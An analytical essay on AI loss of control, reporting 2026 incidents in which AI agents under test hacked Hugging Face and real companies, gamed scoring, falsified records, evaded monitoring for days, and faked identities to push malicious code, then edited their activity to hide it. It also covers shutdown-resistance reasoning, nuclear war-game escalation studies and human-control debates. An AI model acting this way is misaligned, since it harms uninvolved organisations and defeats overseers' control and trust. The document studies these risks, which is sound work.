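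Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But a public paper on ExploitGym mentions a second check, on whether the agent used the specified weakness, and the agents looked for a way to fool it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scoring, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the second check, so the agents could have submitted their codes days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores.

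Nobody had authorised this. The instructions allowed agents to exploit only the specified weakness, and agents wrote in their reasoning (the text that a model produces before it acts) that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, but did so after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours, more than 90 per cent joined the attack. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

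Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had several chances to notice in time. In late May, a team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but decided not to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out the shared service, staff found that an intruder had gained administrator access to it. They rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet. The leaders who handled the outage had not understood how extensively the agents were communicating. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI still did not know its own agents were responsible.

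Once OpenAI knew, it could stop the agents, though not quickly. About five and a half hours passed between the decisive alert on 19 July and the first steps to end the test, and in that time agents gained administrator control over a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down the research model and related models, then found another version running and shut it down on 29 July. Most of the damage was repairable, since the companies could replace stolen credentials and rebuild systems, but the agents had also copied some private data into a public dataset, which is harder to undo. By the three tests, OpenAI had lost control of these agents from at least 8 July to 19 July.

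The independent investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site and could not run the research model. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. There were so many long transcripts that the investigators left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught some of these agents' mistakes and expect they missed others. The message counts are probably more reliable than the account of why the agents under investigation acted as they did.

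### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. Across six of these runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment.

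In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

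It is less clear than in OpenAI's case whether anyone had authorised these attacks. Anthropic had told the models to break in and had set no limits on where they could look, although nobody meant them to attack real companies. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not find any of them until 24 July. The two affected organisations it had made contact with by the end of that month had not detected anything. Because Anthropic found the attacks in records of past runs, they do not show whether its staff could have stopped one under way.

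The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed its own incident much sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

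AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but had not told them what they must not do with it. Nobody had authorised or explicitly forbidden them to deceive strangers. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data traffic on 28 July. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases avoiding harm had depended on human vigilance, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

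Anthropic and AISI reported very different rates of such behaviour. Anthropic found it in six of 141,006 runs. AISI found it in ten of 122, and nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five. Neither figure estimates how often agents do this in ordinary use. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, whereas AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI's runs were also not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

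### Error, bias or misalignment

A configuration error caused Anthropic's incidents, and closing the internet connection would have prevented all of them. At OpenAI, a badly specified objective played a larger part. Training and testing rewarded results, and the scoring could not always distinguish honest results from dishonest ones. During training, for example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program from its behaviour found a way to copy the original. It received a high reward, which made similar conduct more likely in future. OpenAI found that such attempts became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model.

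Neither explanation fully accounts for the behaviour AISI saw. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look unsolvable within the intended scope, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules. But agents also exceeded their scope in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

A fault in the set-up explains how an agent got the opportunity or incentive to act as it did, but doesn't settle whether the agent was merely mistaken. As with the cleaning robot and the vase, one can ask whether better information would have kept the agents out of other people's computers.

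Anthropic's research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, so "error" describes that incident well. The word fits Mythos 5 less well. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' calendars showed the year 2026. Better information might have stopped it, though Anthropic thought it went too far whatever it believed about its surroundings. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real and kept attacking. In two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise, which could still be called a mistake, but "misalignment" better describes the other two.

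The Hugging Face attack involved both a mistake and misalignment. The agents were wrong about how OpenAI would score them. If they had understood the scoring, they would probably have handed in their codes, which would still have been cheating, and left Hugging Face alone. The mistake led them to target Hugging Face, but they were willing to attack an uninvolved company to pass a test because they were misaligned. Some agents may have had a milder reason, which is that OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents and they took the messages on the board as instructions.

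The word "bias" fits in that the agents' errors were not random. More than nine in ten of their decisions leaned the same way, as one would expect from copies of one or two models that were also reading one another's messages. But the word also suggests a passive tilt, like the rangefinder's, whereas these agents pursued a goal competently and found another route when OpenAI's staff closed the one they had been using.

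The developers' own descriptions have shifted towards misalignment. In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). In a later assessment, it wrote that its audits before release had given no warning of "misalignment of this severity". CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that OpenAI had concluded its own breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Misalignment counts as an error under the definition in premise 1, so the premise still holds. But repairing the test environment would remove only that opportunity, and the same model could behave the same way if it found another.

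### Early loss of control or test accidents

There is a good case for treating these incidents as test accidents. People had told the agents to hack and had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, the agents' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons. OpenAI and AISI shut down their agents once they understood what was happening, and Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records. The harm was small compared with Knight's losses, and smaller still compared with the harm from Robodebt. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and a Hugging Face employee who helped to reconstruct the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

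Others take the incidents as early evidence that developers are losing control. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", and one of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, added that it might be the last warning people get. On this view, the agents' lack of malice is little reassurance. They deceived people and broke into companies only to get a passing mark, and a more capable system with an equally mundane goal could do the same with worse results.

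A third view, which the law firm Pinsent Masons attributes to some commentators, is that the disclosures were a stunt to advertise how powerful the models are. This is hard to believe of the largest incident, because Hugging Face made it public before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. It is also hard to believe of AISI, a public body with no model to sell.

The view that the incidents were accidents is right about the harm so far, and the incidents do reveal little about ordinary products. That view is less convincing where it relies on every case having been caught, because we know only about the incidents that somebody found. Anthropic's went unnoticed for up to three months, and the company looked for them only because of what had happened at OpenAI. In the Hugging Face attack, about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed contained records that agents had falsified.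 These were small, obvious experiments aimed at the automatic scoring rather than human readers, but more extensive falsification would have been harder to find.

Every future model will go through a stage with relaxed safeguards, because developers have to test a new model before they know what it can do. OpenAI's research model was never going to have the protections of a public product. Its sandboxes and monitoring were unusually weak, however, and developers can improve both without solving misalignment. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, wrote after Anthropic's announcement that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, though the risk was no longer hypothetical. AISI published a third disclosure less than a week later.

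The most important evidence is still missing, because the METR and Redwood investigation did not examine whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether particular training runs produced the behaviour. METR has argued that an independent inquiry should answer both questions, according to The Decoder. Developers can remove a few badly designed training tasks if those are the cause, but if the behaviour comes from training models to persist at hard problems, they will find that training much harder to give up, because persistence makes agents useful.

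### What the developers changed

OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and restricted their internet access. It also now requires automatic monitoring of the agents' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, they would have stopped the agents on 19 July about five hours sooner.

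OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That may well be true, but the company improved its monitors after studying this incident, and they may do worse on behaviour that nobody has seen before. The value of an alert also depends on how staff respond. On 27 June the staff on call received one, traced it to the right test and let the test continue.

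Both companies are also trying to change the models. OpenAI is training them to ask for help or stop when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Anthropic added a pre-release test in which the environment is misconfigured and the challenge has no permitted solution, but says that finding the most worrying behaviour before release is difficult. AISI will require its staff to justify internet access for each test and will monitor tests as they run.

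The companies also slowed down. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported OpenAI's pause on 18 August. The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards, for the latest models the company meant to release. On 26 August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many workloads involving Astra, its next model, remained on hold until they met stricter security requirements.

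Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It later paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August, according to OODA Loop. The company told reporters it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but according to Gizmodo this began in early April, so the incidents cannot have been the reason.

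These pauses were voluntary, and each company decided for itself when to resume. OpenAI described the setback to its research as significant. Anthropic used the occasion to call for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace.

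## Whether such failures could become catastrophic

Premise 2 is that failures like those described so far could be catastrophic, which here means killing on the scale of a war or putting a system permanently beyond anyone's control. No such catastrophe has happened, so there are no cases to count. But one can trace how one could happen and check which steps have already occurred.

The debate mostly concerns three routes to catastrophe. A government could escalate a war on faulty AI advice, automated systems could trigger one another faster than people can react, or an advanced AI could keep pursuing an unintended goal and resist correction.

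### Bad advice in a crisis

For a language model's advice to lead to a catastrophic war, four things have to happen:

1. A government uses the model to assess a crisis or draft options.
2. The model leans towards escalation in that crisis.
3. Leaders follow the advice, or choose from a list of options that the model has skewed.
4. The other side responds in kind, and nobody stops the exchange before it kills on a large scale.

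Governments have already started on step 1. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that US national security agencies have begun to use commercial models, and that developers are building applications to help senior officials plan for scenarios and compare courses of action. Researchers have mostly studied step 2, by having models play war games.

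In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, an influential early experiment by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), copies of one model played eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions that ranged from disarmament to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (neutral, an invasion and a cyberattack), ran each combination ten times, and scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions. A raw version of GPT-4, which had no training in following instructions or avoiding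 harm, used them in about 7 per cent of its actions.

Those models are long obsolete. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used the newer GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, models led two nuclear-armed states that loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. Every turn, the model on each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

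In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, the crisis reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level moves whose aftermath Payne could observe. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but in only 17 per cent of games without one. Against other models, it won six of eight games with a deadline and lost all four without one. The samples are small, and the deadlines appeared only in particular scenarios, whose other features may have contributed. But *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect from 320 games with four models. Under the basic rules, 65 per cent of games ended in war. When the players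 knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game did. Allowing the players to communicate lowered the share to 42.5 per cent.

Game theory predicts that cooperation can collapse when players know which round is the last, because nobody can retaliate afterwards, so the models may simply have been applying that theory. Real crises rarely have a last round, but they do have ultimatums, and an official who mentions one in a prompt might get more aggressive advice without realising why.

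The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

The result differs from Payne's 95 per cent partly because the studies counted different things. Payne's figure is a share of games, and an average game had about 31 decisions, from two players over almost 16 turns. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, just under half the games would include at least one use. The rest of the difference probably comes from how the studies were designed. Jensen and colleagues asked single questions, whereas Payne's crises built up over many turns.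 His rules also gave territory to whichever side escalated further, so a model that escalated may just have been playing well.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times in Payne's simulations, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser nuclear action, and the program randomly escalated it to imitate miscommunication or technical failure. The program did this to between 5 and 15 per cent of nuclear-level actions and never lowered one. At a rate of 10 per cent, ten such actions have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one accident. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the accident rule deserves a closer look because the post's title would be an accurate headline for these results. Nobody knows the real rate of such accidents, but the two cases illustrate that a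 player who stops one step below total war leaves very little room for a mistake.

### What a simulated crisis can show

Military planners use war games to watch people decide under pressure and to ask them afterwards to explain their decisions. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models produce data about language models and reveal little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They suspect that the models escalate because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to accept defeat or end a war early. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data.

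This is a good reason not to estimate the probability of war from any of these studies, but a weaker reason to ignore them, because anyone deciding whether to trust a model's advice needs data about the model. Some of that data would be worrying even if no model had launched a weapon. Jensen and colleagues put every prompt to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that the answer could easily have been different.

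The language a model reasons in can also affect its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models advised on the last move of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and a launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

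It is harder to say whether the models are biased. They chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the difference may be appropriate. They also had no human experts answer the same questions, so there is no agreed answer to compare the models' answers with. Consistency also does not guarantee restraint. In the crisis scenarios, Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, and its answers were also the most consistent, so asking it again would mostly produce the same advice.

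Elbaum and Panter think the alarm is premature because users can easily reduce escalation. They reran the neutral scenario of Rivera and colleagues with one small model, and adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent. Lowering the randomness of the model's output cut it by 48 per cent. This is good evidence that the model's aggression can be reduced. But even with the instruction, scores climbed over the 14 days, reaching 6.5 on the last day compared with 11.1 without it, and the study did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their objectives. Since such a short instruction had a large effect, a carelessly worded prompt might also increase escalation.

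None of these experiments tested step 3, since no leader received the advice, or showed how human opponents would respond in step 4. Payne suggests that fear helped Kennedy and Khrushchev step back in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that models may lack any equivalent. That fear still has some influence as long as people make the final decision, as most nuclear-armed states say they will. Step 1 has happened and step 2 happens in some settings, but the remaining steps depend on how people would act, which nobody has yet studied in this situation.

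### Chain reactions

Automated systems can also cause a disaster without giving anyone advice. This can happen only if they amplify one another's actions faster than people can intervene, no safeguard stops them, and the damage is hard to undo.

The most important factor is how much the systems amplify each other's reactions. Suppose two systems react to each other once a second. If each reaction is 20 per cent stronger than the last, the reactions will be 38 times as strong after 20 seconds. If each is 20 per cent weaker, they will have shrunk to about 1 per cent of their original strength. A modest difference in settings therefore determines whether a disturbance dies out or keeps growing, and neither owner could see that difference by testing one system alone.

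In the 2010 Flash Crash, according to the joint investigation by the US securities and futures regulators, an investment firm set a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts whose value follows a share index. The program adjusted its selling to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster, and the fall in prices spread to individual shares. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, most prices soon recovered, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

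The crash met the conditions of interaction, speed and amplification, but the exchange had a brake and most of the damage was reversible. The crash shows that chain reactions happen and that a very simple brake can stop one.

Two hostile armies have no equivalent of a stock exchange that could pause both sides, and they cannot undo deaths the way an exchange can cancel trades. The anti-missile guns on warships already react on their own, but most of them respond to an incoming missile and then stop, which is very different from two automated forces responding to each other's moves. There is no well-documented case of opposing forces' automated systems escalating a conflict in this way. Such escalation would become more likely if armies let software decide on retaliation as well as defence.

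Payne's simulation suggests why such an exchange might be difficult to stop. When an accident escalated a player's action, that player knew it was an accident, but the opponent saw only the attack. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of games. Some models tried to take advantage of their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think them reckless. Human governments might behave better and call each other, but only if the exchange lasted long enough for them to do so.

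### Many systems failing at once

Systems that never interact can still fail together if they share a flaw. For example, ten companies might each run a regional power grid with an AI model, each with a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 10⁻²⁰. That would happen on average once in a period billions of times the age of the universe. If all ten run the same model, and the whole risk comes from one flaw that affects every copy at once, the chance is 1 per cent, or about once a century.

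Each company is equally reliable in both cases, so a regulator who inspected them one at a time would find no difference. A shared model even lowers the chance that at least one grid fails in a given year, from 9.6 per cent to 1 per cent. But when one grid fails, its neighbours can usually send power and engineers, which is impossible if all ten fail at once.

Even if only a tenth of each company's risk comes from a shared flaw, the chance of losing all ten grids is still about 0.1 per cent, which is 10¹⁷ times the figure for independent failures. If the shared flaw accounts for all the risk, using two unrelated models, each running five grids, reduces the chance from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

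The true risk lies somewhere between these two extremes, and there is little public data on where. Ten grids are never fully independent, because they share weather, suppliers and enemies even if they don't share software. A flaw in a common model brings down every grid at once only if something triggers it everywhere at the same time, as a faulty update or a coordinated attack might. Otherwise the first failure warns the other nine companies. Copies of a model also don't always act alike, as the inconsistent answers in the nuclear benchmark show. Even a widespread failure would kill large numbers of people only if it disrupted essential services for long enough.

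### An AI that resists correction

The scientists who signed the IDAIS statements worry most about the third route. It starts with a misaligned system that the people in charge try and fail to correct.

An AI system could resist shutdown or correction without malice or a survival instinct. Suppose an agent is tasked with keeping a website online for a year. If someone switches the agent off, the site may go down, so a plan that includes a hidden backup copy of the agent is more likely to succeed. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, because a system that has been switched off or given a different goal is less likely to achieve the original one. But it applies only to systems that plan far enough ahead to consider their own shutdown. Developers can also try to train a model to accept correction even when that means failing at its task, though nobody can yet confirm that such training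 works in every situation.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, is the most authoritative review of the evidence. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the report's conditions for a loss of control: systems would have to become able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. To cause a catastrophe, such a system would also need a goal whose pursuit harms people, and access to something that can do harm on a large scale.

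The report, published in February 2026, found that AI systems were not yet capable of this and that there was too little evidence to say when or how they might become so, according to Computer Weekly. The Hugging Face attack that July added evidence about oversight, because OpenAI's agents evaded it for days. But the agents did not show plans reaching far beyond the test they were taking, and OpenAI could shut them down, largely because they depended on its computers. A model that could copy itself to machines elsewhere and keep running there would be much harder to stop, which is why the IDAIS scientists wanted a red line on self-replication.

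Experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, some call it implausible while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. Such wide disagreement can arise from moderate differences about each step that would lead to a loss of control. If five conditions must all hold, someone who gives each a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, will put the overall risk at about 3 per cent. At 80 per cent each, the overall risk is 33 per cent, and at 10 per cent each, it is one in 100,000. There is no record of past cases to show which estimate is right.

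Multiplying the overall chance of each condition as if they were independent can also make the total too low, because a system that is good at long-term planning will probably be good at evading oversight too. Any single percentage for this risk therefore mostly reflects the assumptions of the person giving it. Governments can take precautions without agreeing on a number, as long as they agree that the risk is large enough to justify them.

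### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known sceptical argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society greatly, but over decades, as electricity did. New models can appear quickly, but hospitals, companies and armies then have to learn where they work, reorganise around them and satisfy their regulators. Meanwhile, people find and fix the faults. A system also has to do unimportant work well before anyone trusts it with important decisions, so if it pursues the wrong goal, people will probably notice while it can still do little damage.

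They conclude that governments should reduce uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient to failures of any kind. They think drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. According to a review on Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss recent work, their argument implies that laws written now to prevent such a catastrophe would be premature and aimed at the wrong problems.

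Narayanan and Kapoor present this as the most likely course of events, without attaching probabilities. They could still agree on a good deal with people who worry about catastrophe, since the median outcome can be benign even if the risk of disaster is 5 per cent. *AI as Normal Technology* and its critics are partly answering different questions. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but argues that some of their predictions, about AI's skill at forecasting and persuasion, have already failed or soon will. It considers biological weapons the most concrete catastrophic risk, but premise 1 does not cover deliberate misuse.

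The prediction about persuasion matters for the routes above because most of the safeguards in them are people, such as the leader who rejects bad advice or the engineer who decides to shut the system down. These people would be less dependable if a model could change their minds.

The incidents of July 2026 raise another problem for the argument from slow adoption. Nobody outside OpenAI had adopted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, yet it reached outsiders' computers during a test. Slow adoption limits the harm from systems that have no effect until people install them, but it gives much less protection against an agent that can break into other people's computers. The experimental drone in Ukraine also suggests that armies at war may not be slow to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the July attacks did little lasting harm and that the companies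 responded by fixing the faults, as one would expect of a normal technology.

### Barriers and present harms

Sceptics also point out that many barriers stand between a faulty output and mass death. If a model recommends a nuclear strike, somebody must still believe it, persuade a head of government and get an order past officers who can question it, because nuclear weapons are not connected to chatbots. Even a program that directly controls something dangerous usually faces physical limits and independent safety systems. If five independent barriers each fail one time in ten, all five will fail together only once in 100,000 attempts.

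The multiplication again assumes that the barriers fail independently, but in a crisis, haste weakens every human check at the same time. If a government uses one model to write the intelligence summary, draft the options and review the draft, it has one barrier, not the three it believes it has. Unlike a random fault, an agent that searches for a way through will try the weakest barrier first and then try again. But the barriers are probably the main reason incidents so far have been small, and people should therefore be careful about removing them to save time.

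A last complaint, which has some force, is that talk of catastrophe draws attention and money away from people whom automated systems are hurting now. The IDAIS proposal to register models above a threshold of compute would not have covered software as simple as Robodebt's. A government with a dozen AI specialists must choose whether they spend the year on hypothetical superintelligence or on the software that stops people's benefits. Supporters of the calls reply that the two problems overlap, and in places they clearly do. Guterres and Spoljaric are asking for limits on weapons that can kill civilians today. A duty to report incidents, or a named official with the power to switch a system off, would have helped the Australians who received false debts and might also help with a far more dangerous system.

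## What human control requires

Almost everyone in this debate, including governments that oppose a new treaty, says humans should stay in control, but they mean quite different things by it. Premise 3 is that human supervision, as people now practise it, will not reliably prevent a disaster. Nobody can judge that claim without knowing what the supervisors are supposed to be able to do.

### Approving, supervising and setting limits

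A person can approve each action before a machine takes it, watch the machine and interrupt it when necessary, or set its goals and limits beforehand and leave it alone. Military writers often call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop".

The US rules on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), use similar categories. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. If an operator can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable, the weapon is also "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A type of target, such as a particular model of tank, does not count as a specific group. The Russian drone that killed three people in Ukraine in July 2026 would therefore probably count as autonomous,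 since its operators had chosen only a category of target.

The boundaries are less clear in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical commander who sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of enemy tanks, which scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether a human selected those targets. The same weapon can also belong to different categories depending on its user's rules. Anduril, a US arms company, makes drones that can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision, but an army could drop that requirement without changing the drone.

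AI agents allow the same choices. A programmer can have an agent ask permission before every command, let it work while she watches, or give it a task in the evening and read the results the next morning.

Setting limits in advance can give people more control than approving each action, because someone who plans a mission may have days to think, while someone who approves single shots may have seconds. An article in War on the Rocks argues that talk of a "loop" falsely implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack, and that the judgement that matters comes before deployment. An artillery crew, for example, cannot call back a shell. But the shell lands roughly where the crew aimed it a minute earlier, whereas an autonomous weapon may attack something that was not there when it took off.

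Officials do not always distinguish between the categories either. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a US defence official as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". If "in the loop" has its usual meaning, this is hard to reconcile with the directive, which allows senior officials to approve weapons that select and attack targets without further human input.

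### What makes control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. The British government had promised that weapons would always remain under human control, but its defence ministry had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) replied that the promise meant little until the government explained what control involved.

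Article 36 named at least three requirements. The people planning and carrying out an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Setting some parameters of a mission beforehand is not enough, because somebody does that even for a fully autonomous weapon.

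These requirements apply to each individual attack. One attack can include several targets, but control stops being meaningful if the weapon goes on to further attacks that each need a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. UNIDIR's *Considering How Meaningful Human Control Might Move the Discussion Forward* noted that people had begun to use "meaningful human control" without adding "over individual attacks", so it was no longer clear what humans were supposed to control. A commander who can recall a fleet of drones controls the fleet, but she may know nothing about the strike that one of them is about to make.

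A briefing by Article 36 (2015) added that control must mean more than people pressing a button when a computer prompts them to. According to press reports, people reviewing the targets marked by the Israeli system Lavender checked only whether the person was male. If these reports are accurate, that review came close to just pressing a button.

The best-known philosophical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which proposes two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

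Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people behind it. It must also do so when the facts are different. If children were near the target, for example, the system would have to detect them and hold its fire. A system that would not do this fails the test, even if no children are there today and the attack is lawful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It gave the right answers but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

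Tracing means that investigators can follow an outcome back to at least one human who designed or used the system. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash by the time it happens, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, an operator who has no time to intervene may still be responsible for accepting a system that gave her no time. If she could not have known this, the responsibility may lie with the designers. The aim is to avoid a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

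On this account, a system could be under meaningful human control even if nobody approved its individual actions, a view Article 36 would reject. The account also explains why someone who approves every action may have no control, for instance because she cannot influence the part of the process that matters. But it is difficult to turn into a rule, because someone has to decide how reliably the system must track moral reasons and whose reasons these are, since they can be the legislator's or the designer's as well as the operator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also point out that a system can be under meaningful human control and serve a bad purpose, much as Robodebt showed.

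### The American and European wording

The US directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". A commander can exercise judgement before launch and have no influence afterwards, so the directive's wording permits weapons that Article 36 would ban. "Appropriate" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement changes with the environment in which a weapon operates.

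Some of the directive's other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch functions off. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The main exceptions are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles, and these may select only objects as targets, not people. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, so it would not cover a military version of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

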